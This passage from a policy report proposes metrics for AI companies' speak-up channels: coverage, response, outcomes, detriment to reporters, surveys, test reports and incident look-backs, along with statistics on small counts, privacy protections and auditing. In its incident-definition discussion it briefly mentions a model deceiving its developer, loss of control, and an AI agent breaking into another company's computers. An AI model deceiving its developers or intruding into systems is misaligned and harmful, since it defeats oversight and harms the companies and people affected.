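|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | People who may use the intermediary, as a share of everyone working for the company, contractors included, at the end of each quarter | Who has somewhere to go | Count people whom nobody has told about it |
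| Safety concerns | Separate safety concerns received in the year, by severity, per 1,000 people covered; a separate total for personnel matters | How many hazards staff bring to the intermediary | File safety concerns as personnel matters, or lower their severity |
| First response | Safety concerns that a person answered in substance within seven days, as a share of all received | Whether anyone reads them | Send quick replies that say nothing |
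| Action, and who decided | Result of each safety concern one year after it arrived, with the decision-maker's post, as a share of all received | Whether hazards go away, and who judges that | Call a plan a repair |
| Disagreements and appeals | Reporters who dispute the result, who appeal, and who win, each as a share of reporters told the result | Whether the people who saw the hazard think it has gone | Leave cases open, or not mention the right to appeal |
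| Detriment | Reporters from one year who describe detriment within 24 months, as a share of those who answered; also the number who did not answer | Harm that reporters notice | Contact only the contented ones |
| Outside staff survey | People who had a safety concern in the past year and told nobody, as a share of respondents who had one | Unheard concerns | Leave out contractors, or hold the survey just after bonuses |

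Counting safety concerns separately from personnel matters requires a rule for reports that involve both. If an engineer reports that her manager shouted at her for refusing to skip a safety test, the report should count as a safety concern, with a note that it also involves a personnel matter. If the company could choose only one category, it might count the report as a personnel matter and leave it out of the safety total.

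ISO suggests sorting new reports by how likely and how severe the harm is. An AI company could use three levels, based on what would follow if the reporter were right:

- High: people could die or suffer serious injury, or the company could lose control of a model or have it stolen.
- Medium: a safeguard or required test is missing or does not work.
- Low: any other safety concern.

Someone outside the team involved should assign each concern's severity level. California's definition of a catastrophic risk would make a poor top level because nearly every real concern would fall below its threshold.

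An automatic email can meet the ICC advice on acknowledgement, so the measure counts only replies from a person who has read the concern. The three months for feedback is too long when the concern is about a model that the company plans to release next week. A regulator could also ask how many high-severity concerns were still open on the day of each release.

Each concern's outcome would fall into one of six categories: fixed and checked, fix agreed but unfinished, risk accepted, no hazard found, too little information, or still open. At an AI company, "risk accepted" may be the largest, because experts often disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough and somebody has to decide. Accepting a risk can be reasonable, but the record should show the decision-maker's role, because a reader would judge the decision differently if that person was also responsible for launching the model on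 time.

If no reporters appeal, they may be satisfied or may not know that they can. The intermediary should therefore ask each reporter, when their case closes, whether they agree with the result, and record any disagreement even if the reporter takes it no further. A reporter who disagrees may be wrong, but if half of a company's reporters disagree, the regulator should look more closely at that company.

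The regulator could adopt the ISO definition of detriment, which includes threats, isolation and a failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm. It excludes action over a reporter's own misconduct or poor performance if that is unrelated to the report. Nowers and Terracol recommend asking people who complained of retaliation about their experience when the case closes and, where possible, six months or a year later. The proposed measure would extend these questions to every reporter and continue them into the second year.

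The survey should ask workers whether they had a safety concern in the past year and, if so, whom they told. This is a better question than the one Nowers and Terracol would ask, which is whether workers would report wrongdoing if they witnessed it, because people can easily say yes to that. Suppose 3,000 people reply, 150 had a concern, and 45 of those told nobody. The share who told nobody would be 30%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That estimate, based on 150 people, is far more precise than any the company could calculate from a handful of cases. An outside firm should hold the replies, and the regulator should set the survey's wording and date.

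### Three measures that go further

The next three measures are also this report's proposals and are not among the 74 indicators, although the first uses Soltes's method of sending invented inquiries to company hotlines.

| Measure | Definition and denominator | What it would show | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Test reports that the company logged and answered properly, as a share of all that the regulator sent | Whether the channel works | Learn to spot the tests |
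| Careers of reporters | Changes in pay, promotions and departures among reporters after 12 and 24 months, compared with matched colleagues | Harm that reporters cannot see or do not mention | Wait until month 25, or choose the colleagues |
| Earlier warnings | Serious incidents that someone had raised beforehand, as a share of all serious incidents in the year | Whether warnings reach people who act on them | Call incidents minor, or search badly |

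#### Test reports

Soltes could use public web forms, but an AI company may open its channel only to staff who log in. In that case, the board would have to give the regulator a working account without telling the people who run the channel. As a test, the regulator might ask whether a team can skip a required evaluation because an earlier model passed it. The question would accuse nobody, and a good answer would explain who has the authority to decide.

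#### Following reporters' careers

AIWI wants companies to publish the share of reporters who left after speaking up. That share means little unless it is compared with the share of colleagues who left over the same period. If 15% of staff leave each year, about 28% will have left after two years even without retaliation.

The method has to work without telling the company who the reporters are. It could go as follows:

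1. The intermediary asks reporters for consent and sends the names of those who agree directly to an outside analyst.
2. The company sends the analyst personnel records for its whole workforce, so its file reveals no interest in anyone.
3. For each reporter the analyst picks five colleagues with the same kind of job, grade, length of service and last performance rating before the report.
4. After 12 and 24 months the analyst compares the two groups' total pay, including shares, and their promotions and departures.

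The performance rating has to predate the report because a poor rating afterwards may be part of the punishment. The comparison group should include colleagues from other teams as well as the reporter's own. If a company closed the whole team that had raised a concern, comparing the reporter only with teammates would show nothing unusual.

Even careful matching leaves differences between the two groups. People who speak up may be unhappier at work or have more job offers, and some safety researchers resign in protest. The analyst could ask people who left for their reasons, though a settlement may stop them from answering. A gap between the groups would justify investigating particular cases, but would not prove retaliation.

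#### Looking back from incidents

Every measure that starts with a report misses hazards that nobody reported. Starting with incidents avoids this problem. After each serious one, an outside reviewer would search the previous 12 months of intermediary files, meeting notes and messages, interview staff, and choose one of four findings:

- The intermediary had heard about the problem, so the failure came after the report.
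- Managers had heard in some other way, as two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.
- Someone had noticed but told nobody, which suggests fear or a sense that speaking up is futile.
- Nobody had noticed, so a better speak-up office would not have helped.

California's law offers a starting definition of a serious incident. According to LawAI, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The four kinds are access to a model's weights that leads to injury or loss, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers might fit none of them. A regulator should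 add such break-ins to the definition, along with any event that made the company stop a training run or withdraw a model.

The main danger is hindsight, because in a company that writes thousands of messages a day, somebody will have worried about almost anything. The reviewer should count a warning only if it identified the same weakness that the incident exposed, and should run the same search on a few comparable projects that had no incident. If 80% of incidents had earlier warnings but so did 70% of the projects without incidents, the warnings did little to distinguish the two.

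### When the numbers are small

An AI company's intermediary may receive very few safety concerns. If it averages six a year and they arrive independently, it will receive ten or more in about 8% of years even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. In any given year, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one of five such companies will receive ten or more.

Suppose next that all 12 reporters answer the follow-up questions and none describes detriment. The result is still compatible with a true detriment rate of up to about 22%, the one-sided 95% upper limit. At that rate, the chance that all 12 escape harm is 0.78<sup>12</sup>, or about 5%. At a rate of one in ten, all 12 would escape harm 28% of the time. If only eight of the 12 answered and none described detriment, the limit would rise to 31%.

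Departures are also hard to interpret. If three of the 12 reporters leave within a year, their departure rate is 25%, compared with 15% for all staff. But at the 15% rate, three or more of the 12 would leave by chance about 26% of the time.

Combining years or companies helps a great deal. The table shows the same proportions with more data.

| Data combined | Reporters | Chance of at least two-thirds more safety concerns than expected | Highest detriment rate compatible with no cases | Chance that at least a quarter of reporters leave, if 15% of staff do |
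|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, one year | 12 | 8% | 22% | 26% |
| One company, three years | 36 | 0.6% | 8% | 8% |
| Five companies, one year | 60 | under 0.1% | 5% | 3% |
| Five companies, three years | 180 | under 0.1% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Pooling data can also hide problems. If one of five companies with 12 reporters each harmed half of its reporters and the others harmed none, the combined rate would be 10%, which would not show that all the harm happened at one company. Combining years can hide a sudden change. If a company expected to have six safety concerns a year has six, six and then ten, its three-year total is 22 against an expected 18. A total that high or higher would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The last year alone is a stronger warning, because ten or more concerns would happen by chance only about 8% of the time.

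The regulator should look at figures for single years as well as combined years, and read the files when a figure looks odd. Reading ten files takes a day or two and would probably explain more than a significance test. If seven of the ten were about the same model, the regulator would know to investigate that model next.

### Publishing without exposing reporters

Detailed figures could reveal who raised a concern, as they could at a small ombuds office. Nowers and Terracol advise organisations to replace small counts with categories such as "none" and "1–3", and to give exact figures only for counts above three or five. Keeping zero separate is sensible because a zero identifies nobody and is useful to know.

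Reporting a small number as a range does not hide it if readers can calculate it from the other published figures. For example, if a company reports nine safety concerns in total, five of medium severity and two of low severity, readers can work out that the other two were high-severity even if the company withholds that number. To prevent this, the company would have to withhold a second figure or give the total as a range.

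Rolling totals, in which each year's publication covers the latest three years, make the counts larger and blur the timing, but comparing them can still reveal the count for a single year. If the total is 18 for 2027 to 2029 and 21 for 2028 to 2030, there were three more concerns in 2030 than in 2027, so anyone who knows the 2027 figure can calculate the 2030 one. A company that uses rolling totals should therefore never publish single-year figures. It would also have nothing to publish until the third year.

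Any total that combines companies' figures must cover at least three companies, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. California's law may not yet cover three large developers.

These protections limit what the public can learn. If the published figure is that between one and three of 12 reporters suffered detriment, the rate could be anywhere from 8% to 25%. The regulator should therefore receive the full data in confidence, with one line per concern showing the quarter, severity, result, decision-maker's post and any detriment, but no names or technical details. The law would have to exempt these records from public-records requests. The precautions that Nowers and Terracol recommend to companies, such as limiting access to trained people who need it and logging every attempt to open a file, make as much sense for a government office.

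### Who could check the figures

One advantage of having few cases is that an auditor can read every safety file instead of a sample. The auditor could reassess severity levels, confirm that a repair was made, and check whether the person who accepted a risk had the information to judge it.

Concerns that the company never logged are hard to find. One remedy is to give each reporter a random code and have the auditor run a web page where anyone could enter a code to check whether that concern was in the year's total. The page would not reveal how many codes there were. The regulator could also send test reports. If it sent 20 and the log contained only 17, the log would probably be missing real concerns too.

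The ISO definition of an audit includes internal audits, so a rule that required only "an audit" might let a company use its own staff. AIWI prefers a recurring independent audit and offers companies free help finding auditors. Accountants are good at checking records but cannot tell whether an AI safeguard works. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can, but they rely on the companies for access. A team with both kinds of expertise would work better, and the regulator could approve its members even if the company paid them, as the NRC did at Millstone.

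Illinois requires independent audits from 2028, which could be a chance to collect this data. An auditor can check a company's safety procedures without looking at how the company treated people who said it was ignoring those procedures, so the state would need to make sure the audits cover both.

Employees could also help check the data. According to LawAI, California protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. If the law required accurate data, a worker who knew that the company had left out concerns could report the omission with that protection, without having to show that anyone was in danger.

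### Objections

#### Targets distort behaviour

Once a figure matters, people find ways to improve it without improving what it is meant to measure. Managers at Millstone stopped counting some trouble spots, and executives elsewhere have aimed for zero hotline reports. A regulator can reduce this temptation by setting no pass mark for any measure and penalising only missing or false data. It can also read the measures together. If a company answers quickly but its reporters mostly dispute the results, it is probably rushing. A low number of concerns is less reassuring if the survey shows that many people kept quiet.

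Companies will still care about their figures, because bad figures lead to inspections, and some will coach their staff before a survey. Test reports and incident reviews are harder to manipulate, because the outsiders who run them do not depend on what the company chooses to record. If a regulator could have only a few of the ten measures, the best choices would be those two and the survey.

#### Staff may fear being tracked

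Tracking workers' pay for two years after they speak up requires a list of who they are, and that list would be valuable to an angry executive or an opposing lawyer. The measurement could also do harm by discouraging workers who hear about it from reporting at all.

The intermediary should take the concern first and mention follow-up only later, as something the reporter can refuse. Under the ICC guidelines, companies should not keep reports longer than necessary, but Nowers and Terracol accept keeping records long enough to protect reporters from retaliation, which would cover 24 months. The analyst should delete the names after the second comparison.

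These precautions may not persuade people who already distrust their employer. The survey could ask whether the follow-up would deter them from reporting. If many said yes, the regulator should drop the comparison of careers and keep the telephone calls, which need no personnel records. That loss would be acceptable because, with a dozen reporters a year, the comparison would take several years to produce a useful result.

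#### Legal privilege

US law generally keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice out of court. Companies may argue that this privilege covers investigations of staff concerns, and that giving the results to a regulator would let people who sue them demand the same documents. They could also extend the privilege by having lawyers run the reporting channel. LawAI notes that California does not specify who should run it, and that in-house lawyers have a duty to the company, which may deter people from reporting.

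Most of the data would not include legal advice. Legal privilege covers what a client and lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts, such as when a concern arrived, whether the company changed a safeguard, and who approved the change. The regulator should ask for those facts whichever department handled the concern, so that a company could not avoid the rules by sending everything to its lawyers. Reading whole files is harder because they may contain legal advice. The company could remove that advice before the auditor sees the files, but the auditor should then record how much was removed.

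The law could also provide that giving documents to the regulator does not waive the privilege. Courts in other states might not honour this, and companies would have a fair complaint if a court refused to.

#### Burden

Ten measures are far fewer than 74, and two 15-minute calls to each of 12 reporters would take only six hours. The survey would take about 417 hours of staff time if 5,000 people spent five minutes each on it. Reviews of serious incidents would probably take the most time, but companies investigate those incidents anyway, so the extra work would be searching for earlier warnings.

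The same rules would be excessive for a developer with 60 employees, and hard to follow without exposing people who report concerns. Several small companies could share one outside intermediary. It would receive enough concerns to publish a combined figure, and staff would not have to trust a channel run by their own employer.
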